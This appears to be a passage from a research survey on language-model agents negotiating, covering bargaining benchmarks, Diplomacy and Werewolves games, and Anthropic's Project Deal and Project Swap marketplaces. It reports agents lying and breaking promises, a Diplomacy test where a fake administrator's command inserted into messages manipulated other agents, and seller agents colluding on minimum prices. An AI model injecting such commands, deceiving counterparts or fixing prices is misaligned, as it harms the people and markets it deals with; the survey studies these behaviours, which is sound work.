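The researchers also tested each model with a harness that tracked the other side's offers and planned the next move. The harness raised the joint gain between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903 and between copies of Grok 3 from 0.854 to 0.962, but made no detectable difference for GPT-5. A ranking of models by joint gain therefore partly reflects how well they do without such help.

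Negotiators that take a high share do not always behave in ways that would attract allies. In the job and licensing scenarios, another language model judged how often each side lied and how suitable it seemed for repeat business. Negotiators that lied more than their counterparts tended to take slightly more of the gain, about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Those rated more suitable for repeat business tended to take about 1.8 points less. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so negotiators had no later chance to refuse to deal with a counterpart that had lied.

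### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with business students. In Main Street, they bargained over the price of a small property. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain in the 68 negotiations analyzed. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model's own ability to claim value, since it did significantly better than the students both with and without the harness.

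However, GPT-5 always played the buyer against student sellers, so the 60.3 percent combines any skill it had with any advantage of being the buyer. Service Quote shows that a role alone can produce an advantage of this size, at least in a similar price game. Games between two students, or between two copies of GPT-5, would have provided a baseline for how well buyers do.

The Hire Talent sessions avoided this problem by assigning students to both roles. In 40 negotiations, GPT-5, always using the harness, took 46.2 percent of the gain and the students took 53.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students had just been trained in this kind of negotiation, which may also help explain why they did better than in the price game.

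GPT-5 faced both other models and people only in the Hire Talent scenario. With the harness, it ranked first among the models, and its skill score implies that it would take about 62 percent of the gain when playing an average model from the other 12. It had no such advantage over trained students, so success against a varied set of models was a poor predictor of success against them.

### Roles and prompts in a supply chain

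Games between copies of the same model can measure the advantage of a role in a negotiation, as they can for countries in Diplomacy. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied supply-chain buyers and sellers bargaining with private information. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the gain and the seller got the rest.

The researchers then paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another, with each model in a pair playing both buyer and seller, so this game was played both between copies and between different models. All 1,440 negotiations between different models ended in agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that the 37.9 percent reflects two agents with the same tendencies and isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.2 as a buyer.

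When two models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the split of the joint gain shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller, and negotiations in which it was the seller also lost more of the possible joint gain. Replacing a copy with Qwen3-Max can therefore change both the size of the gain and how it is split, depending on which role Qwen3-Max takes.

The instructions had an even larger effect on the division. Liang and Xu told agents how patient to be, independently of how much a delay would cost the firm they represented. These instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their analysis explained. Two instances of one model with different instructions about patience may therefore differ more than two developers' models do.

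### Agreement, capability and price

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found full agreement between different models, but not every bargaining game produces this result. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series than with those from other series. GPT-4o did so in four of five simulated markets, but GPT-4o mini was an exception. This fits the finding that similar models cooperate more, but GPT-4o's result could also occur if GPT models tend to agree with any opponent. To show that similarity itself increases agreement, researchers would need to subtract each partner's usual agreement rate.

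A model that wins a larger share of the gain can also close fewer deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested each model as both buyer and seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6 percent of the gain as a seller but had the lowest deal rate in that role, 91.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and kept only 24.3 percent of the gain. OpenAI's o3 had the highest deal rates, at 98.0 percent as a buyer and 95.6 percent as a seller. A firm that chose its agent by share alone would overlook the deals that a tough negotiator loses. Because the results are averages over five opponents, they don't show how any of these models would change if its partner were a copy.

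In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on another comparison of five leading models. Yale said the analysis gave some of the clearest answers yet about which system does better when two agents bargain, but its announcement named neither the models nor the winner. The bilateral-trade study has a similar design but is not confirmed to be the same work. Without knowing which models were assigned to each seat, it is unclear how many of the 15,000 negotiations help to rank them.

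*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in groups of up to ten agents. More capable models created more value together, but stronger agents also extracted more from weaker ones. Agents coped better with differences in capability when bargaining over a treaty than when dividing items or a public budget. Replacing one of two equally capable copies with a stronger model might therefore increase the total gain while leaving the other player worse off.

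Such a loss can look small when it is expressed as a percentage of the price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more in retail negotiations than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,050 for a product and the seller would accept $950. A 2 percent price increase, from $1,000 to $1,020, would cut the buyer's share of the $100 joint gain from 50 to 30 percent.

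### Choosing a model as a move in a larger game

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) analysed negotiations between copies of a model together with negotiations between different models. The two sides divided a set of items that they valued differently. The researchers treated each model as a "meta-strategy", a single choice that determines how an agent will negotiate in any situation described in its prompt. They then estimated a "meta-game", in which the players choose models and the payoffs come from the resulting negotiations, and looked for its equilibria.

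A meta-game, in which users choose the models that negotiate for them, shows why both kinds of result are needed. Two users may pick the same model, so the payoff table must include what that model earns against its copy. It must also include what the alternatives earn against that model, so that a user can tell whether switching would pay off. With the earlier example's invented soft, average and tough models, the tough one is best whatever the other user picks. Both users would therefore choose it and earn 40 points each, although they would have earned 60 each by both choosing the soft one.

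The Trust-and-Split results of Piche and colleagues give a real table of this kind. Their generous agents earned 49.9 points with each other, but a user could get 50.6 by switching to a greedy agent, so two generous agents are not an equilibrium. Two greedy agents are an equilibrium, at 27.5 points each, because a reciprocal agent would get only 26.2 against a greedy partner. Two reciprocal agents, earning 41.6 each, are also an equilibrium, because either user would do worse by switching.

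Suppose many users meet at random, with a fraction p using reciprocal agents and the rest using greedy ones. A greedy agent's expected score is 27.5(1 − p) + 30.0p points, and a reciprocal agent's is 26.2(1 − p) + 41.6p. The reciprocal agent does better once p is above about 10 percent, so a fairly small group of reciprocal agents could make reciprocity the better choice for everyone else.

But the 41.6 points come from pairs of reciprocal agents from the same training run. If different developers' reciprocal agents earned only 30 points when paired with each other, a reciprocal agent would do no better than a greedy one against a reciprocal partner, and would still do worse against a greedy partner. No developer would then have a reason to switch to reciprocal agents, however many others had.

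## Games with three or more model players

In a two-player negotiation, either player can stop a deal by refusing it. With three players, two may be able to make a deal at the third's expense. A player then needs partners as well as good terms, so only games with three or more players can test claims about coalition-building.

### Three copies and a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, used roughly the smallest game in which two players can combine against a third. Three representatives each try to maximize their own group's points. One of them, the proposer, picks a plan from a menu, and all three vote on it. If the plan fails, every group gets a fallback payoff. The same model plays all three roles, with a separate call for each action.

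GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game offered eight plans, exactly one of which would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game under majority rule and under unanimity, both with and without showing the proposer the other players' messages. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 votes passed a new plan, and every one of those plans left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two of the 24 votes passed a new plan, and both plans helped all three groups. Copies of the model therefore readily formed two-against-one majorities when the rules allowed it, even though the third player was also a copy. Seeing the messages made no clear difference to how much the proposers conceded.

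Ali then had Qwen3-Next-80B play 60 simpler games under unanimity. Before the proposer chose, the representative whose group was most at risk publicly asked for one of four plans. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (the request) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| P2 (the offer) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| P3 (the fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

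The requester voted against P2, so all three groups got the fallback. P4 would have given the proposer 57 points instead of 41 and left the other two better off as well.

In all 60 games, the requester asked for a plan that helped everyone, but only six games ended with one. That number rose to 31 when the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit. Choosing plans at random would have put such a plan to a vote about 30 times.

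Across both versions, the requester vetoed all 83 plans that would have reduced its group's score. The proposer was the same model and knew that its offer needed three yes votes, so it would have predicted the veto if it had worked out how it would vote as the requester. These proposers mostly failed to predict how their copies would vote, although copies are in principle well placed to do so. Ali did not test committees of different models. The 60 games also provide little evidence about persuasion, because the requester could only name a plan and could not argue for it.

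### Six parties and one deal

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a larger game adapted from an exercise that teaches people to negotiate. Six parties, including an environmental league and a labor union, negotiate over five issues in a construction project. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. The parties propose deals in random order for 24 rounds, and then the lead party proposes a final one. This final deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the lead party and one other with a veto. In the basic version, 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and 12 of those meet all six minimums.

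Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models and reported results for one model at a time, with 20 games per model. In the table below, the GPT-4 figures come from the original study, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Final deal passes | All six minimums met | One party left out |
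|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 5% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-72B's deals pass slightly more often than GPT-4's, but every Qwen deal that passed left one party below its minimum. The other five players may have done this by mistake rather than as a deliberate coalition, because the minimums are private.

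The comparison between models also depends on the game version and the prompt. Mistral-Small's rate fell from 80 percent in the basic version to zero in another version with the same number of passing deals. GPT-4o mini's rate in the basic version ranged from 5 to 65 percent, depending on which reasoning steps the researchers included in the prompt.

Success in this game may not require negotiation. Garcia, Hajkova and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* that in many scenarios a single agent could do about as well as a group of negotiating agents. A high rate of passing deals may therefore show only that a model can find a workable compromise, not that it can persuade parties who could refuse it.

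Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report no games between different models in their main results. Their closest test gives some of the parties different instructions, so the players in a game follow more than one policy. A greedy party tries to maximize its own score, and a saboteur tries to prevent a deal. The table shows how often the final deal passed, again with GPT-4 figures from the original study.

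| Instructions | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| Environmental league greedy | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| Lead party greedy | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| All greedy | 50% | 15% | 26% |
| Environmental league a saboteur | 90% | 85% | 63% |

A greedy lead party reduced agreement with all three models. It can hold out for a deal it likes because it has a veto and makes the final proposal. A greedy environmental league reduced agreement with GPT-4, but agreement was higher with the other two models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the remaining parties may have conceded sooner. With 20 games per condition, however, GPT-4o mini's rise from 55 to 80 percent is only five games. A lone saboteur also has limited power when the other five parties can pass a deal without its consent.

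### One economy with two seat plans

Feng and colleagues ran their trading economy both with copies of the same model and with a mixture of models. Players need one another's goods to keep production going, but bid against one another for colonies and technologies. In the same-model games, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models with the best final results, and GPT-4o mini did much worse. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from 20 mixed games. Strong models generally remained competitive in these games, but Feng and colleagues describe the two sets of results as "related but not identical".

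As in PieArena, both the players and the measure change between settings, so the results could disagree even if every model behaved the same in both. Suppose a trade earns a model 10 points and its partner 12. In a game between copies of the model, the trade adds 22 points to the group's total. In the mixed tournament, the same trade may hurt the model's Elo rating because it helps a rival more and Elo ratings are zero-sum.

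Some mistakes also matter less among copies of the same model. Ships, which players use to bid in auctions, are worth about one point each, but the models often gave more than that for them. In one recorded trade, GPT-4o mini gave DeepSeek V3.2 three units of industry, worth three points, for a single ship. When two copies make such a trade, one gains the points the other loses, and the group loses only if the goods end up with the copy that has less use for them. A model that overvalues ships will keep losing points to players who value them correctly.

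The models also made poor use of the bargaining power that a third player can provide. In one game, an agent held a scarce technology token that several others wanted. It accepted the first reasonable offer instead of asking for a higher one or letting the buyers compete.

Twenty games are too few to determine which of these effects changed the rankings, or to order closely matched models. If ten models shared 20 six-player games, for example, each would play an average of 12, spread across species with different strengths. A large gap between a frontier model and a small one might be visible despite that noise, but two models with adjacent ranks could easily swap places by chance.

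### Teams of copies

Among these studies, *SocialGym*, a collection of games by He and colleagues, reports the largest gap between a same-model and a cross-model result. In its version of Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves and know each other's identity. They kill a player each night, and by day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes someone out. One villager, the Seer, can secretly check other players' identities. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once the remaining villagers no longer outnumber them.

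In the tournament, one model plays both werewolves and another plays all four villagers. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89 percent of games against other models, but only 37 percent in separate games where GPT-5-mini also played the villagers. The win rates differ because the villagers were different. GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77 percent of their votes for a werewolf. Villagers played by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so with only 16 percent of their votes, below the 43 percent expected from random voting.

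The tournament results give a rough estimate of how well GPT-5-mini's werewolves would do against its own villagers if copies have no special effect on each other. Each model played 27 games on each side.

1. Across all models, werewolves won 56 percent of games, which is odds of about 1.27 to 1.
2. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 24 of 27 games, or odds of 8 to 1. This is about 6.3 times the average odds.
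3. Other models' werewolves won only one of 27 games against GPT-5-mini's villagers, or odds of 1 to 26. This is about 33 times worse than average.
4. Combining the two effects gives 1.27 × 6.3 ÷ 33, or odds of about 0.24 to 1, which is a win rate of about 19 percent.

The actual rate of 37 percent is higher than the estimate, but the estimate would have been 33 percent if the other models' werewolves had won one more of those 27 games. The difference is therefore not a clear sign of a special effect between copies, and 37 percent is what one might expect when strong werewolves meet very strong villagers.

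This fits another check by He and colleagues, who estimated each model's rating separately from games against strong, middling and weak opponents. Win rates depended heavily on the opponent, but the ratings, which account for opponent strength, changed by only 8 points on average. The check combined 18 games and excluded matches between copies of the same model, so it could miss an effect that occurs only in one game or only between copies.

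Same-model results would be a very poor way to rank the models as werewolves. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37 percent of games against copies of the same model, the lowest rate of the ten models, while Gemma 3 12B's won 90 percent.

The werewolves also don't negotiate their coalition, because the rules put them on the same team. The villagers' problem is closer to a real negotiation, since they have to agree on a target without knowing whom to trust. He et al. tested how much the villagers relied on discussion by replaying the same games without it. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96 percent of games with discussion and 30 percent without. With extra private reasoning in place of discussion, they won 22 percent, so the benefit came from what the players told one another.

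But the villagers were all copies of the same model, so the Seer that reported its findings and the villagers that accepted them shared a policy. Four different models might not accept each other's reports as readily. Placing a GPT-5-mini Seer in a village of other models would show how much of the 96 percent depends on the shared policy.

Copies can also vote together with very little persuasion. In Insider, players guess a secret word by asking questions, then try to identify the one player who knew it from the start. In games where someone found the word, Qwen3-1.7B's teams caught the insider 76 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5-mini's teams. The Qwen3-1.7B players asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word itself, which revealed its role. When one copy accused the insider, the others repeated the accusation word for word.

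### One model against six copies

The benchmark by Duffy and colleagues comes closer to testing coalition-building, because Diplomacy players choose their own allies. Each tested model plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small. Players exchange three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games run up to the game year 1925.

France's score is the number of years it survives after 1900 plus the number of supply centers it holds. If France wins early, it also gets a point for each year left. Surviving to 1925 with ten centers is worth 35 points. The table shows some of the results, with margins of error.

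| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The benchmark clearly separates the strongest models from the weakest, but not the top few from one another. The one-seventh baseline does not apply to this score. The natural substitute is Devstral-Small's own average as France, which the published table of scores omits.

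Because France's six opponents are copies of one another, any coalition against France is a same-model coalition. Shared habits could help them agree on a joint attack, making the test harder than one against six different models. They could also share a weakness, so that a message that persuades one persuades the rest. A high score shows that a model can handle six players that share one policy, but not that it could hold together an alliance of players with different policies.

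In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested whether a model could break up an alliance against it. They created a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one phase of negotiations to improve those relationships. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers ran 20 trials for each of six methods of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Another method, inserting a fake administrator's command into the model's messages, shifted relationships more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

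Starting every trial from the same position makes the comparison of persuaders fair, but all the listeners were copies of one small model, which may have been unusually susceptible to fake commands. The experiment also measured only what the listeners recorded about Turkey, such as a change from "enemy" to "neutral", and did not check whether they later stopped attacking.

#### Do messages help or hold back a strong player?

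Other powers tended to view o3 favorably even when it had a large army, and viewed Kimi-K2 much less favorably. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether good relationships had held o3 back by making it less likely to take territory from friendly powers, so they repeated the benchmark for both models without messages.

| Version | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |
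| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |

o3's lead was 2.45 points smaller with messages than without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The lead is statistically significant in only one of the two versions, which is not enough to show that messages changed it. That would take a test of the difference itself, which the researchers do not report. Their p-values imply standard errors for the lead of roughly 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

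Even a reliable change could have several explanations. Messages might hold o3 back, as the researchers suggest, or they might help Kimi-K2 by letting it threaten its neighbors. Messages also let the six copies of Devstral-Small talk to each other, and the copies may have coordinated better against o3 than against Kimi-K2. Comparing how the copies coordinated in the two sets of games would help separate these explanations.

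#### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also examined how often four of the models kept their promises as France, using eight games for each. One instance of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, at 35.2 percent, and Kimi-K2 the most, at 51.2 percent. The rates varied widely with the kind of promise:

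| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To stay out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support another player | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The kinds of promises Kimi-K2 made explain only a little of its high overall rate of broken promises. Nearly half were promises to join an attack, which every model often broke. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them. Most of the difference between the two models comes from promises not to attack or interfere, which Kimi-K2 broke much more often.

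Many of the broken promises may not have been betrayals, because a promise counted as broken if the model failed to act on it for any reason. Promises of support are especially easy to break by accident, because the list of possible moves in the order-writing instructions leaves out support for other players' units, so a model has to work out those orders itself. The judging is also uncertain. In a check of 50 messages, three versions of the GPT-4o judge agreed 84 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

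#### Kimi-K2 and stronger opponents

Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 became much more restrained against stronger models, and they describe two games as examples. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 gave it up despite having a defensible position. Kimi-K2 was soon down to its last unit, which it agreed to disband, and it also passed o3 information about Italy.

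If this pattern is general, a model's behavior against six weak copies would be a poor guide to how it treats stronger players. But two games are very thin evidence, and much besides the opponent differed between them. Kimi-K2 was a dominant France in one and a threatened Turkey in the other, and a player in a weak position has good reason to be more accommodating. The researchers could test this better with their method of replaying a single position, putting Kimi-K2 in the same seat, facing the same demand, and changing only the model that makes it.

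### A different model in every seat

*SocialGym* also includes two six-player games in which players form their own alliances and a different model plays each seat. In Survivor, the players discuss and vote one another out until three remain, and a jury of eliminated players then picks the winner. Dead Last also starts with discussion and votes, but eliminating a player requires a strict majority. The last three players share 100 points only if they all propose the same split.

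A study by He and colleagues found that when a player called on the others to vote someone out, 65 percent of the other players' votes went to the named target, compared with 24 percent expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74 percent of the others' votes went to that player, who was eliminated 69 percent of the time. The voters were all different models and free to ignore the call, so a shared policy can't explain why they followed it.

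These figures are some of the most direct evidence that a model can assemble a coalition, but they may partly reflect good prediction. A player that predicts whom the others are already likely to remove can name that target and appear to lead. Counting only a player's first call against someone does not rule this out, because others may have named the target earlier. Researchers could measure the influence of the call itself by replaying the same discussion with the call removed or aimed at someone else and comparing the votes.

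The models also usually avoided voting against their allies. After GPT-5-mini declared an alliance with a named player, its next vote spared that player 98 percent of the time, though a random vote would have done so 73 percent of the time. When it promised to vote against a particular player, it did so 92 percent of the time, far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Both rates cover only the next vote, so they don't show how long the alliances lasted.

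Players coordinated less without discussion in both games. The share of Survivor votes that went to the eliminated player fell from 78 to 62 percent, not far above the 55 percent expected from random voting. In Dead Last, the share of finals in which all three players proposed the same split fell from 40 to 2 percent.

He and colleagues report no same-model version of either game. A same-model Dead Last final would be particularly revealing. Different models almost never agreed on a split without talking, but three copies of one model might, because copies so often give the same answer when they need to match. If they did, they would appear much better at reaching agreement, even though none had persuaded another.

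## Marketplaces where agents traded real goods

Two experiments at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had agents trade things that people owned, on behalf of people with their own tastes, whereas in most negotiation games researchers decide what each outcome is worth to each player. Anthropic could repeat the market with the same people and goods but different models as the agents.

### One market, run four times

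Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market held in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents took turns in random order on Slack to list items, make offers and close deals. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

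Anthropic ran four separate versions of this market at the same time:

| Market | Agents | Participants could watch | Real exchange of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | No | No |
| D | All Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants learned which market was real only after they completed a survey. In Market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their users then met to hand over the goods. No goods changed hands in the mixed markets, so all the evidence about Haiku comes from simulated sales of real possessions.

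Markets A and D were same-model games, but each involved many policies because every agent had its own instructions. One participant, for example, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agents could recognize one another as copies. In Market A, an agent that had permission to buy itself a present offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". Another developer's model could not have made the same appeal, but one exchange doesn't show that the appeal affected the price.

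### What a stronger agent was worth

Participants in Markets B and C were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so differences between the two groups are good evidence of the model's effect. To estimate the effect on the number of deals, Anthropic compared how many deals each person made in one mixed market with how many they made in the other. This prevents people with especially desirable goods from distorting the estimate.

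| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The price estimates rely on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, the average price was $3.64 higher when Opus was the seller. The median price across all four markets was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial.

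One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 for it and got $65 after several buyers bid against one another. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from competition between buyers. In Feng and colleagues' trading game, the agent with the scarce technology token failed to use such competition.

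One weakness of the price estimates is that the models were assigned at random but the trades were not. The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found keener buyers instead of bargaining harder with the same ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect on prices. The distinction matters for claims about bargaining skill, though it may not matter to a user who gets more money either way.

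Some of the Opus users' extra deals may have come at Haiku users' expense, because when an Opus agent buys the only snowboard on offer, no Haiku agent can buy it. Giving everyone Opus therefore might not add two deals per person.

### Why the all-Opus markets could not show the advantage

Anthropic's price analysis can be written as

price = usual price of the item + effect of the market + s·S + b·B

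Here S is 1 if the seller has Opus and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the buyer. Anthropic estimated s at $2.68 and b at −$2.45. In Markets A and D, S and B were 1 in every sale, so those markets alone cannot separate the effects of the seller's model, the buyer's model and the market itself on price. Their sales still helped indirectly by giving Anthropic a better estimate of each item's usual price.

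An all-Haiku market, which Anthropic did not run, would not have solved the problem. The table shows the price differences the estimates imply for the same item relative to a sale between two Haiku agents.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus seller | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Prices in an all-Opus market would be only 23 cents higher than in an all-Haiku market, because the seller's and buyer's advantages almost cancel out. A researcher who compared only those two markets might miss that each user would gain more than two dollars per deal by having the stronger model.

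As in the earlier meta-game, each user would gain by switching to the stronger model, but once everyone had switched, prices would be almost back where they started. Users could still benefit if stronger agents matched people with goods better. Better matches would create value, whereas a change in the price of a given item only affects how much of the value each side claims.

### Why the raw price gap is larger

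Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63, a difference of $5.55. But the estimates above imply a gap of only $2.45 for the same item.

The remaining $3.10 may reflect differences in what the agents sold. The mean price across all the markets was $20.05, well above the median, so a few expensive items could change an average. For example, if Opus made 100 sales to Haiku and four were for $90 items instead of $12 ones, the average would rise by $3.12.

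Another possibility is that Opus does especially well as a seller against Haiku, beyond Opus's general advantage as a seller and Haiku's general disadvantage as a buyer. This would be a pairing effect like g in the earlier payoff formula, and Anthropic's analysis has no term for it. The raw averages can't separate this effect from a difference in the goods traded.

### Whether people noticed

According to the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the losers don't even notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Averages near the midpoint could include unfair deals that favored opposite parties and balanced out. But participants' satisfaction with their deals didn't differ significantly between the models either.

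Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, explains this by saying that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This is plausible for a real market but fits the survey less well, because Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets, without saying which models produced them.

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A few dollars may have mattered less to them than what they bought and sold. With 28 people, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so there was no clear preference for Opus, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate one.

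### Books in six offices

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. They talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agents understood their users' tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. An early sign of this problem appeared in Project Deal, where one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already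 owned. A person's satisfaction with a trade is therefore a poor measure of negotiating skill unless researchers also check what the agent knew about that person.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. Repeating the same market many times makes such comparisons more reliable, because a chance early trade can change which books are left for everyone else. Project Deal had only two markets of each kind.

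Project Swap also tests the effect of instructions better than Project Deal, because the researchers changed the instructions while keeping the people and books the same. In Project Deal, participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed from the rest in other ways. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

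Instructions still appear to have had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, agents told to be ruthless had a slight edge in the book experiment. Some more cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This helps the group but leaves the agent's own user worse off. It may also work better among Claudes than in a market where another developer's agent would take the better book.

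The finding that models matter more than instructions may not hold in other settings. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, instructions about patience mattered more than the choice of model. The result of such a comparison depends on how different the chosen models are and how different the instructions are.

### Different models or stronger models?

Haiku is both a different model from Opus and a weaker one, so Project Deal can't fully separate the effect of using different models from the effect of ability. Anthropic notes that an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), reached similar conclusions about model size in simulations where agents negotiated the prices of real consumer products. This makes ability a likely explanation, although *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found that larger models did better within Google's Gemini series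 but not generally across the models it tested. An experiment with two equally capable models from different developers would show the effect of using different models more clearly.

Opus and Haiku are also related models. If related models agree more readily, as the *MERIT* results suggest, a market with agents from several developers might produce fewer deals than Project Deal's mixed markets did.

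Agents that run on the same model can also behave in ways that affect a whole market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximize their own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Similarity did not always help the agents, since those in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, partly because the agents presumably won't all be Claudes. Without results from the same pricing game played by different developers' models, it is unclear how much the collusion depended on the sellers' similarity.

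*Who Should Know What?* (2026) examines how the amount of information agents receive affects trade, bargaining and auctions in simulated markets, and it has different models swap roles. In trade, the strongest effects matched those in same-model games, but one disadvantage of full information that had appeared between copies of the same model persisted only in some groups of markets. Same-model results were therefore a useful but incomplete guide to mixed markets.

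The participants in both of Anthropic's experiments were colleagues, which may have softened the bargaining. One Project Deal participant said he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic did not make that market especially competitive, and agents working for rival companies might behave quite differently.

Each deal in Project Deal also needed only one buyer and one seller to agree. Other bidders could raise the price of the ruby, but nobody had to win a vote or keep an alliance together. A market could test coalition-building if some deals required several participants, such as a bulk discount available only if five buyers agreed on how to split the cost.

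## Games with people and models at the same table

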